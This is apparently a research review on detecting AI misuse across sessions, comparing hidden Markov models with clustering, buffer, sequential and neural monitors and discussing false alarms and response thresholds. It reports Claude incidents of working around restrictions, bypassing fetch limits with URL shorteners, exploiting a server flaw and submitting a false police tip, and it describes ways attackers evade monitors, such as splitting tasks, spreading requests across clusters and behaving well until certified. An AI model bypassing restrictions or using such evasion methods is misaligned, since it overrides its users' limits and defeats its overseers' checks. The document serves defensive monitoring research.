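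An HMM can still estimate whether an agent has been hijacked, partly by tracking when it reads outside text, which hijacking requires. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the probability of hijacking is 2 percent after the agent reads an unfamiliar web page and 0.1 percent otherwise. The agent then sends an email that a hijacked agent is 40 times as likely to send as one that hasn't been hijacked. The probability of hijacking rises to 45 percent if the agent had just read such a page, but only to 4 percent if it hadn't. Tracking what the agent reads would help less for agents that read web pages all day.

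When planted text hijacks an agent, the tracker should assign suspicion to the web page or document that contained the text, rather than to the account. Otherwise the victim will look like an attacker in the next session. The scorer also needs protection, because it reads the same text and might follow instructions in it.

### Stages without a plan

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes harm without an attacker. The company groups the cases into four categories:

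- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used URL shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that most of the behaviour was "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

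The kill chain doesn't fit unplanned actions, but a hidden state in an HMM only has to change the probabilities of what happens next, so it doesn't have to be a step in a plan. For persistence, the states could be working normally, blocked by a restriction, looking for a way around it, and past it. An error message would suggest that the agent is blocked. A new attempt with a different credential would suggest that it is looking for a way around the restriction, while a message telling the user about the obstacle would suggest a return to normal work. To estimate the probabilities, researchers would need labelled runs in which agents meet restrictions and sometimes stop.

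Even these states wouldn't cover every case. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Nothing in Fortune's account suggests that a restriction blocked the agent first. Filling in forms was a natural part of its task, so a tracker might have had no warning before the harmful step. A rule requiring approval before an agent submits a form to the police would be more useful here than an estimate of the agent's stage.

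In other cases the stages are clear but don't show that anything is wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking evaluations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. A stage tracker could have correctly reported exploitation in these runs, but it would have done the same in a harmless simulation, because exploitation was the task. The important evidence was where the calls went. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents, it began by looking for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses.

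## How do other monitors detect misuse across sessions?

Other monitors mostly store evidence, such as the most suspicious requests or a whole transcript, and have a language model or neural network judge it. They don't estimate how far an attack has progressed. The design most relevant to misuse spread over several accounts catches more campaigns, and catches them sooner, than a monitor that reads one context at a time, but it still misses many. None of the studies discussed here tests an HMM on the same data as these monitors.

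### Grouping requests by meaning

Brown and colleagues, who showed how poorly a single-context monitor handles work split between fresh agents, also built a monitor to close that gap. It is a stateful monitor, meaning that it keeps information from earlier requests when it judges a new one. It handles each request in up to five steps:

1. Score: a language model reads the current context and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
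2. Embed: another model turns the context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. Assign: the monitor compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster and adds the request to the closest one. If even the closest is too different, it opens a new cluster.
4. Gather: each cluster stores suspicious contexts from any account, without exact duplicates and with the highest scores first.
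5. Escalate: if the request's own score is high, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious contexts, a language model reads the request together with the worst of those contexts and decides whether to refuse it.

For step 3, write e for the request's embedding and cⱼ for the centre of cluster j. The monitor picks the cluster with the largest product:

j* = argmaxⱼ (e · cⱼ)

Comparing requests with cluster centres reduces computation. In a hypothetical example, if the monitor had sorted a million stored contexts into 5,000 clusters, each new request would take 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. The language-model call in step 5 takes far more computation, but few requests need it. For about 99 percent of requests, the delay was close to that of a single-context monitor.

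A cluster triggers step 5 only if it holds a minimum number of contexts above a set score and its highest scores add up to at least a set total. Several moderately suspicious requests can therefore lead to a review even if none would alone. The prompt for step 5 instructs the model to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one. This instruction and the removal of duplicates limit double counting when a customer's agent repeats the same job every night.

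The monitor clusters sessions only by how similar their content is, not by account identity. An attacker therefore can't erase the record by opening a new account, but unrelated people may share a cluster.

### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues mixed 50 attack tasks into harmless transcripts from coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test five times with new harmless samples. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request in it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused at least one request.

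| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single-context | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single-context | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-context, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The single-context monitor's detection rate was much higher here than the one in five quoted earlier for the same kind of attack, probably because a single refusal anywhere in a campaign now counts as detecting it.

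When there were a hundred harmless conversations for each attack conversation, the stateful monitor caught 85 percent of campaigns with fewer than half the false positives. Brown and colleagues report that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and a large provider would see far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one.

The stateful monitor also detected campaigns sooner. At the setting that caught 85.0 percent of campaigns, its detection time near the slow end of the distribution was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a single-context monitor that caught 68.3 percent. This measure counts missed campaigns at their full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer of them. An attacker may still achieve a lot in 25 steps.

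Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and that ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false positives. The final version checks several related clusters for each request and passes on only the most suspicious contexts.

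The exercise also showed that the monitor could catch repeated jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse. People who attempt them tend to reuse variations of the same prompt, and these fall into one cluster even when they come from different accounts. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after about 8,000 tokens (units of text, usually a word or part of one). This is good evidence that memory across sessions helps the monitor in a way that a longer context does not.

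Brown and colleagues write that stateful monitoring "helps to catch but does not solve distributed cyber misuse". It works best when the parts of an attack resemble one another. Each task in their tests was a self-contained security puzzle, so its parts probably had much in common. In a real intrusion, scanning a network and copying a database might produce very different requests, and clustering by meaning could separate them. A stage tracker needs those requests in one sequence, so this kind of clustering may work poorly for it.

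### Keeping only the most suspicious requests

In an earlier study, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argued for giving monitors a memory of each user. They built a set of biology and cybersecurity questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models can't answer. They then tested whether a monitor could recognize users who pursued such questions through smaller, harmless-looking requests.

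Each simulated user had sent between 10 and 400 requests. The monitor scored every request separately and kept the 30 most suspicious in a buffer. A language model read the buffer and labelled the user as harmful or benign. The results use AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one:

| Model | Judging single requests | Judging a user's buffer |
|---|---|---|
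| Llama-Guard-3-8B, trained on similar attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained much more from the buffer, which suggests that a monitor needs some reasoning ability to use a history. However, one column measures the ranking of requests and the other measures the ranking of users.

The buffer also worked better than a window of the latest requests, which loses old evidence as new requests arrive. But false positives rose considerably for every classifier when harmful requests made up only a small share of a user's history. The method also assumes the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one stable account.

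A buffer avoids a problem the HMM had in the earlier examples, where a few quiet signals were enough to lower suspicion. Quiet requests never enter a full buffer of suspicious ones, so they can't dilute it. But busy honest users look more suspicious over time, as they do with a slow cumulative score. At the three-stage model's rates for ordinary use, a user's buffer contains about two suspicious entries after 30 signals and about 24 after 400, when it may look much like an attacker's. A monitor should therefore consider how many requests the 30 entries came from.

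Azarafrooz tested a similar buffer across sessions, with room for 50 message fragments. The benchmark has two versions of the same 26 attacks. In the original version, every attack has at least one session that looks suspicious by itself. In the reworded version, 12 of the attacks have none. There are also 14 plainly harmless scenarios and 14 that resemble attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all of them, with three different inputs:

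| What the model read | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | Plain harmless scenarios flagged (of 14) | Attack-like harmless scenarios flagged (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The full log of all sessions | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| The 50 selected fragments | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

A monitor that read the full log was no better at catching the reworded attacks than one that read single sessions, even though every log fitted easily into the model's context. It apparently missed some of the evidence among the harmless messages. The buffer did best on the reworded attacks and raised the fewest false alarms, but the test covered only 26 attacks and one family of models, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

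### Rereading the transcript after every message

A sequential monitor is a language model that reads the conversation so far each time a new message arrives and judges whether the parts add up to something harmful. In 2025, Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed lightweight versions with prompts that also work on cheap models. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested nine of these prompts and other monitors, for a total of 17 configurations, in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*.

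Pramod and colleagues' benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts. In some, a user splits a harmful task into smaller requests, and in others, an attacker hijacks the agent through a tool's output. They counted how many harmful transcripts each monitor flagged and checked whether the first flag came at a useful time. To judge the timing, they defined a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes with the tool call that carries out the attacker's goal. A flag before the window may interrupt harmless work, and a flag after the window comes too late to stop the attack.

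These are the results for six monitors run on the same small model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Thresholds were limited to those that flagged at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts:

| Monitor | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: flagged | Split tasks: first flag in window | Hijacking: AUC | Hijacking: flagged | Hijacking: first flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
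| Reads everything, judges the overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | – | – |
| Reads everything, judges the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotes suspicious passages, then scores the quotes | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Yueh-Han and colleagues' basic prompt | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% | 0.511 | – | – |
| Yueh-Han and colleagues' step-by-step prompt | 0.958 | 94.9% | 26.1% | 0.585 | 22.0% | 0% |

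A dash means that no threshold kept the false positive rate to 10 percent.

Reading the history helped monitors detect split tasks. The monitor that saw only the current message flagged 78 percent of them, while the others flagged at least 93 percent. Yueh-Han and colleagues' prompts, which were written to detect split tasks, worked well.

The same prompts did little better than guessing on hijacking. They are used to judge the messages that users and tools send to the agent, but the planted instruction also appears in the harmless transcripts, where the agent refuses to follow it. Only the agent's actions distinguish the hijacked transcripts from the harmless ones. A defender who wants to block planted text whether or not the agent obeys it might therefore find these prompts more useful than their benchmark scores suggest.

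Every monitor timed its flags poorly on split tasks. Even the best monitor placed its first flag inside the window only half the time, and most of the remaining flags came too early. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the share of flags inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

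The monitors also had trouble with refusals. In some transcripts, the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have committed to a harmful action. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these transcripts on most models. Such a flag would be a poor reason to interrupt the agent, but it could be useful in a record that tracks a user across sessions, since a refused request is still evidence about the person who made it.

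Rereading takes much more computation as conversations get longer. With 50 messages of equal length, a monitor that reads each message once processes 50 message lengths, while one that rereads everything after each message processes 1 + 2 + … + 50, or 1,275, about 25 times as much. Using a small model reduces the computation, and on split tasks, sequential monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with a model of 2 billion parameters.

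One Gemma model wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools in all the completed transcripts, so the results may differ for real agents. Each transcript covers a single run, with no gaps between sessions or changes of account.

### Neural networks with a learned memory

Two security companies have trained smaller networks to detect jailbreaks that develop over a conversation. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe a recurrent network, which is the closest of these rivals to an HMM. It condenses each message into an embedding and uses it to update a hidden state of 2,048 numbers:

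hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ h̃ₜ

Here hₜ₋₁ is the old state, h̃ₜ is a proposed new one, and zₜ contains a weight between 0 and 1 for each number in the state. The network calculates these weights from the current message and the old state, so it can learn to leave the state almost unchanged after small talk. An HMM also combines an old estimate with new evidence, but it uses the same rules at every step.

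The network was trained on 437,058 conversations. In a test with 210 jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations, it caught 83 percent of the jailbreaks, and 86 percent of its alarms were correct, so it raised false alarms on about 3.5 percent of the harmless conversations. Among the other monitors with similar or better precision, Granite Guardian caught the most jailbreaks, at 57 percent. The network processed each message in 19 milliseconds, compared with 125 for Granite Guardian and 317 for GPT-5 nano, whose figure includes network latency.

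None of the four language models in this test did better with the full conversation than with only the last five messages, and three did worse. More history didn't help by itself in Azarafrooz's test either.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A small model summarizes each message separately. A second network compares the summaries and can also use individual words when more detail is needed.

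Reading each message separately avoids comparing every token in the conversation with every other token. For 24 messages of 256 tokens each, a standard transformer makes about 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Reading the messages separately takes about 1.6 million, plus a much smaller number to combine the results.

Hu and colleagues trained the system on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others:

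| Monitor | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical transformer | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same message reader, but averaging the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |

The transformer beat a much larger general model, though it had the advantage of training on similar kinds of attack. Replacing the transformer's second level with a plain average lowered detection by more than 16 percentage points, so the way a monitor combines messages can greatly affect detection.

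Neither network followed users across sessions in these tests. The recurrent network could in principle save its hidden state at the end of a session and load it in the next, as an HMM could with its belief. The transformer keeps only the last 24 messages, so it would lose evidence from older sessions.

### How do they compare with an HMM?

| Monitor | What it remembers | Does order matter? | Training data | Cost per request | What a reviewer can check |
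|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMM | One probability per stage | Yes | Labelled attacks, or a good starting guess | A few multiplications, plus the cost of producing the signal | The belief after each signal and the probabilities behind it |
| Clustering monitor | Suspicious contexts from all accounts | Very little | Labelled traffic to set thresholds | One language-model call, an embedding and a search; rarely a further call | The stored contexts |
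| Buffer of suspicious requests | 30 to 50 requests or fragments | Very little | Enough to build a good scorer | Scoring, plus a language-model call on the buffer | The stored requests |
| Sequential language model | The whole transcript | Yes | None beyond the model's own | A call that grows with the transcript | A written explanation, sometimes with quotes |
| Recurrent network | 2,048 numbers | Yes | 437,058 conversations | 19 milliseconds | Mainly the risk score |
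| Hierarchical transformer | The last 24 messages | Yes | 98,626 conversations | One pass through a small network | The weight given to each message |

The buffers and the clustering monitor sort their evidence by suspicion, so they discard most of the information about order. A small calculation shows what an HMM gains by keeping it. The table compares the final belief in the earlier four-signal example with the result for the same signals in reverse:

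| Order of signals | Ordinary use | Reconnaissance | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, quiet, probe, credential | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Credential, probe, quiet, probe | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.07 |

An alarm with a threshold of one half for ordinary use would go off in both cases. Order mainly affects the estimated stage, with the probability of exploitation falling from 0.51 to 0.07. A monitor that ignores order may do nearly as well as an HMM at flagging suspicious users, but defenders have more reason to use an HMM if they need to know how urgent a case is.

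Published tests only loosely fit the idea that tracking order helps detect misuse. Azarafrooz's buffer, sorted by importance, did better than a full log in chronological order. In Zavrak's study of tool calls, decision trees that ignored order beat networks that linked the calls. Hu and colleagues' transformer uses order and did much better than averaging across messages, but it can also give important messages more weight, so order may not explain the gain. Shuffling the messages and measuring how much accuracy falls would be a more direct test.

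An HMM clearly takes less computation than rereading past sessions, and it can use the suspicion scores that a single-context monitor already produces. But its accuracy depends on those scores. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found that a monitor that added up harmfulness scores over a conversation caught only 12.1 percent of successful jailbreaks while flagging 15.1 percent of clean conversations. An HMM would also have trouble detecting misuse if harmful and harmless messages got similar scores.

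An HMM also makes it fairly easy to trace an alarm to the signals that caused it. This helps less if the signal is a score from a language model, because the reviewer still has to work out why the score was high. A reviewer can read the contexts that Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor collected, but the monitor prompts its final model to return only a score and a decision, with no reasons.

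Written rules can make a monitor's findings easier to explain. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that extracts facts from a conversation, each with supporting evidence, and checks them against forbidden patterns written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A reviewer can then see which rule the conversation broke and which messages broke it. The rules cover only patterns that someone has thought to write down.

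Researchers don't yet know whether an HMM would detect more misuse than these monitors, but the data for a basic comparison now exist. Pramod and colleagues' labels for 1,059 transcripts of split tasks mark where the agent first commits to harm and where it completes the goal. Those two points divide a transcript into three stages, so researchers could estimate an HMM's probabilities by counting.

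Scores from the monitor that reads only the current message would be suitable observations for an HMM, since earlier text wouldn't be counted repeatedly. With three stages and scores from 1 to 10, the HMM would have 35 probabilities to estimate. Pramod and colleagues plan to release the stored scores, so the comparison would need no new language-model calls. However, the labels allow only forward movement, so they couldn't be used to estimate how often attackers go back a stage.

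Such a comparison should use different tasks for training and testing. Zavrak found that a detector using only details such as tool names scored an AUC of 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in both sets, but 0.64 when they didn't. An HMM could similarly appear to recognize attacks when it had only learned the usual order of tools in each task.

Azarafrooz's benchmark is the closest match for misuse across sessions because it arranges sessions in order and marks the step that achieves the attacker's goal. Its 26 attacks are too few to both train an HMM and test it reliably, but they could provide a first test for an HMM trained on other data.

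## How many false alarms follow, and when should the defender act?

Even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms if it watches many honest users and few attackers. The defender therefore needs more than one response. The choice depends on how likely each attack stage is, how much damage it could do, and how much harm a mistaken response would do.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an AI provider has a million accounts, and 100 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 85 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. That gives 85 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. Catching all 100 attackers would barely change this, but lowering the false positive rate would:

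| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 46% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 89% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about computer networks. Its example is a small site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even if the intrusion detection system catches both, it can wrongly flag only about one event in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 percent of its alarms are genuine.

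Axelsson expected operators to stop paying attention long before that. No experiments on intrusion detection had tested this, but studies of power stations, mills and ships suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. Several detectors Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. An HMM that monitored system calls came close to the required rate, though on data that may not represent other systems.

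The three-stage example in earlier sections assumed that attacks are common, with 1 percent of users starting in reconnaissance and 2 percent of ordinary users moving there at every signal. If both figures are 100 times smaller, the probability of ordinary use after the same four signals is 0.94 instead of 0.14, and the probability of exploitation is 0.03 instead of 0.51. A tracker trained only on recordings of attacks would greatly overestimate the probability that real users start in or move into an attack stage.

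A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the provider's case, one flag raises the probability that an account is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 119. A second flag of the same quality would raise it to 42 percent if the two were independent. This is the main argument for combining evidence over time.

### Four kinds of false positive rate

The number of false alarms at a 1 percent false positive rate depends on whether the rate applies to accounts, conversations or signals. Suppose each of the million accounts has 50 conversations a month, with 20 signals in each. The rate produces about 10,000 false alarms if it applies to accounts, 500,000 if it applies to conversations, and 10 million if it applies to signals.

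To convert a false-alarm rate per conversation into a rate per customer, the defender has to know how the errors cluster. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of conversations at random, about 40 percent of honest customers will get at least one flag in a month. If the errors all fall on the same few customers, such as security researchers, the share could be close to 1 percent. The published rates for Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor are per conversation, so they don't show how many customers it would wrongly flag.

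Detection rates also depend on whether a study counts campaigns or accounts. Suppose an attacker uses 20 accounts and the monitor has a 10 percent chance of catching each one. The monitor then has an 88 percent chance of catching at least one, so a study could report a detection rate of 88 percent if it counts campaigns or 10 percent if it counts accounts. On average, 18 of the accounts would remain active.

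The period over which a detector is scored also matters. Axelsson asked how much data a detector should examine before an attack counts as missed. If a monitor flags an attacker in the fortieth session, a study that scores whole accounts would count that as a success, even though the attacker may have finished after the tenth.

### From a belief to a decision

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that base rates create: responding to every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the IDS useless. Comparing costs helps to resolve it. Let p be the probability of an attack, L the loss that a response would prevent, and c the cost of using that response on an honest user. The response is worthwhile if pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

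p > c ÷ (c + L)

If the loss from an attack is 200 and the loss from a brief delay is 1, the threshold is 0.5 percent. If the loss from suspending the account is 50, the threshold is 20 percent. A flag that is right 0.8 percent of the time would therefore justify the delay but not the suspension.

The loss also depends on the stage. Årnes, Valeur and colleagues (2006), in *Using Hidden Markov Models to Evaluate the Risks of Intrusions*, included this in a risk score for each machine on a network. Their HMM has four states: good, probed, attacked and compromised. The risk at time t is

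Rₜ = Σᵢ γₜ(i) C(i)

where γₜ(i) is the current probability of state i and C(i) is its cost. For a student database, they suggest costs of 0, 5, 20 and 50, and for a student's laptop 0, 1, 2 and 5. If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 and 0, the risk is 1.75 for the database and 0.25 for the laptop.

With these costs, a database with a 90 percent chance of being probed has a risk of 4.5, while one with a 10 percent chance of being compromised has a risk of 5. The second deserves attention first. It is also more urgent, because a defender can often wait for another signal before acting on suspected reconnaissance, but waiting on a suspected compromise may mean losing the data.

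The score also depends on the order of the signals. If it weights reconnaissance at 1 and exploitation at 20, the four signals from the earlier comparison give a risk of 10.5 in their original order and about 2 in reverse. An alarm based only on the probability of ordinary use went off in both cases.

Årnes and colleagues set the probabilities by hand and tested the score on DARPA 2000 and on three days of real traffic from the Technical University of Vienna. In the DARPA recording, the three victims reached the maximum risk of 100 during the break-in and again during the final flood. The team excluded alerts from the flood and one noisy router, which made up 99 percent of the total. About 10 percent of the remaining alerts had a priority above 80, compared with 2.5 percent of alerts in the Vienna traffic, which contained no known incidents. One Vienna machine repeatedly reached the maximum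 risk because a user's habits triggered false alerts.

Adding up the scores can hide an attack. Each quiet machine in the DARPA test had a long-run risk of 1.09, so the network's 1,016 machines totaled about 1,107 when all were quiet, about the same as 11 fully compromised machines. A provider with a million accounts should therefore rank accounts individually.

An attacker can also lower the score after a break-in by triggering minor alerts, which make an earlier stage look more likely. Årnes and colleagues considered a model that never moves back to a less serious state, but under a steady stream of alerts every machine would drift towards the maximum score. Keeping the highest recent score alongside the current one might be a reasonable compromise.

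### Which alerts should analysts check?

If checking a flag takes 20 minutes, checking all 10,084 flags in the provider's case would take 3,361 hours. In *Human-in-the-loop Cyber Intrusion Detection Using Active Learning*, Kim, Dán and Zhu (2024) used an HMM to decide which alerts an analyst should check.

For each type of alert, the model has one probability that an attacker causes it in a given state and another that legitimate activity causes it. When a perfectly reliable analyst judges an alert to be false, the system halves the first probability for that alert and doubles the second. When the analyst judges it to be true, the system does the opposite. The changes are smaller for less reliable analysts. The system then recalculates the belief and uses it to choose the next alert.

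The Max Ratio policy picks the alert whose verdict should most change the likelihood ratio between an attack and no attack. The Max KL policy picks the alert whose verdict should make those two explanations easiest to tell apart. Under either policy, the chosen alert may not be the most alarming one.

The team simulated a denial-of-service attack with four states and nine types of alert, using probabilities that Holgado and colleagues had estimated. Each step lasted 20 minutes, and an analyst could check one alert per step. The team set the detection thresholds so that false detections were 18,000 steps apart on average, or 250 days. They also simulated a stealthy attacker who set off the most informative alert a tenth as often. The table shows how much Max KL reduced the time to detection, compared with always checking the type of alert that is least often false:

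| Analyst's error rate | Ordinary attacker | Stealthy attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 65% |
| 20% | 60% | 59% |
| 40% | 16% | 26% |

With perfect analysts, Max KL detected 70 percent of stealthy attacks within 20 steps, compared with 27 percent for the fixed priority. Without analysts, the system detected none. Max KL with one check per step detected attacks at least as fast as the fixed priority with four checks per step.

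When analysts chose at random which stealthy-attack alerts to check and were wrong 40 percent of the time, detection took longer than with no checks. Most of the alerts they checked were false, and they mistakenly confirmed many of them.

These gains are probably larger than a real defender would see. The simulation generated alerts from the same HMM that the system used to interpret them, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that performance could drop against an attacker who changes strategy. Their model also gives an attack a 5 percent chance of starting at each step, or about one attack every seven hours. For a typical account at an AI provider, the defender's belief that an attack is under way would have to start from a much lower base rate.

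### Tests that run after every signal

A monitor that tests its evidence after every signal has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies how to detect changes in language models and in the models that judge them, measured this effect. A standard test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm on 67 to 75 percent of streams in which nothing had changed. A test designed for continuous use raised one on 3 percent of them.

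Such a test can use the likelihood ratio

Mₜ = P(o₁, …, oₜ | attack model) ÷ P(o₁, …, oₜ | ordinary use)

The ratio starts at 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if the ratio reaches 1/α. If the model of ordinary use is correct, Ville's inequality implies that the probability of an honest user ever causing an alarm is at most α, however often the monitor checks.

In the three-stage example, the ratio after each of the four signals is 1.08, 1.03, 1.56 and 7.08. If α is 1 percent, the threshold is 100, and a second credential-like signal would raise the ratio to 159. With a million honest accounts, this α allows up to 10,000 false alarms. Limiting them to 100 requires a threshold of 10,000, which the ratio would pass only after three more credential-like signals instead of one. If 1 account in 10,000 is malicious, an account with a ratio of 10,000 has about a 50 percent chance of being malicious.

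*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) uses a similar ratio to certify that an agent rarely causes security violations. Each run without a violation raises the ratio, and each violation lowers it. Suppose the true probability of a violation, given everything that has happened so far, never falls below an unacceptable rate q. The probability that the agent is ever certified is then at most the chosen error rate, even if the runs influence one another.

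So the guarantee holds even when signals depend on earlier ones, as long as the probability at every step stays within a limit. For a monitor that looks for misuse, an honest user's chance of sending a suspicious signal must never exceed the rate in the model, whatever came before. In an earlier example, an honest agent that had just sent a probe sent another 50 percent of the time. The model's rate is 5 percent, so the guarantee would fail.

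*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by learning the ratio for whole sequences of scores. The method is meant to stop agents heading for a wrong answer, but it could also score misuse. It sets the threshold using the highest ratio from each of many successful runs. A false alarm rate of 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence, requires at least 299 successful runs, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000.

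A provider has plenty of accounts to sample, but if 1 in 10,000 is malicious, a random sample of 30,000 would include about three attackers. With the minimum number of runs, the threshold equals the highest ratio in the sample, so a single undetected attacker could set it too high.

Singh's guarantee also ends when the test ends, so an attacker can let the agent behave normally until it passes and then interfere. Singh demonstrated this with an agent doing simulated banking tasks. All 48 of its assessment histories passed, and the agent then continued from each one both with and without attacks. It committed violations in 96 of 192 tasks with attacks and in none of the 191 tasks without them.

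Continued monitoring reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks when the monitor could permanently stop the agent, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current ratio. The monitor raised no alarms in 48 series without attacks. But the agent carried out only 12.21 of the 24 tasks on average, so part of the drop came from the agent doing less work. Violations per completed or attempted task still fell from 0.50 to about 0.31.

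Relaxing checks for trusted customers is therefore risky. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions using "account trust signals" to reduce false positives. A patient attacker could build up that trust with months of ordinary work, or steal the key of a customer who already has it. A good record can justify starting with less suspicion, but the provider should keep testing new signals.

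### Matching the response to the stage

*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) studies a network defender with three possible actions: revoke user certificates, block addresses that the IDS has flagged, and block all outside traffic. The paper proves that the best policy is to take each action when the probability of an intrusion reaches a threshold, with each threshold at least as high as the one before. The proof for several actions assumes, roughly, that higher alert counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion, which may not hold for an attacker who triggers few alerts.

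Their model has only two active states, intrusion and no intrusion. For an AI agent, the stage should affect the choice too:

| Response | When it fits | Harm to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Log the signal | One odd signal in ordinary work | A private record that others might obtain |
| Ask the user | Possible reconnaissance, or an action that doesn't fit the request | An interruption |
| Slow the agent down or use a weaker model | Repeated reconnaissance | Delays and poorer results |
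| Send the case to a human reviewer | Possible exploitation | A stranger reads private work |
| Block the pending call | Likely exploitation, or possible data theft | A failed or half-finished task |
| Suspend the account | A reviewer has confirmed an attack | Loss of access to the service |

Asking the user works best when an outsider has hijacked the agent, since the user can reject an action they never wanted. An attacker who controls the account will approve the action and learn that it was flagged. Human review may be too slow for the last stages of an attack, so it is better to block any action that can't be undone and have someone review it afterwards.

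*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. The system sends flagged requests to a weaker model, a mild response that is meant to make the low threshold tolerable. A new classifier blocked one reported way around the safeguards in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

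Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5 and switched them to a weaker model, because misuse could be catastrophic. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a better classifier later reduced these switches by about 85 percent. A high possible loss can justify a low threshold for blocking, but the best way to help honest users is to improve the evidence.

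A switch shouldn't automatically count against the account because, as Anthropic notes, web pages, files and other text the user didn't write can trigger it. Users also need to know when a switch happens so they can challenge it, even though visible safeguards are easier for attackers to probe. Anthropic apologized for using invisible safeguards on Fable 5, calling the choice "the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026).

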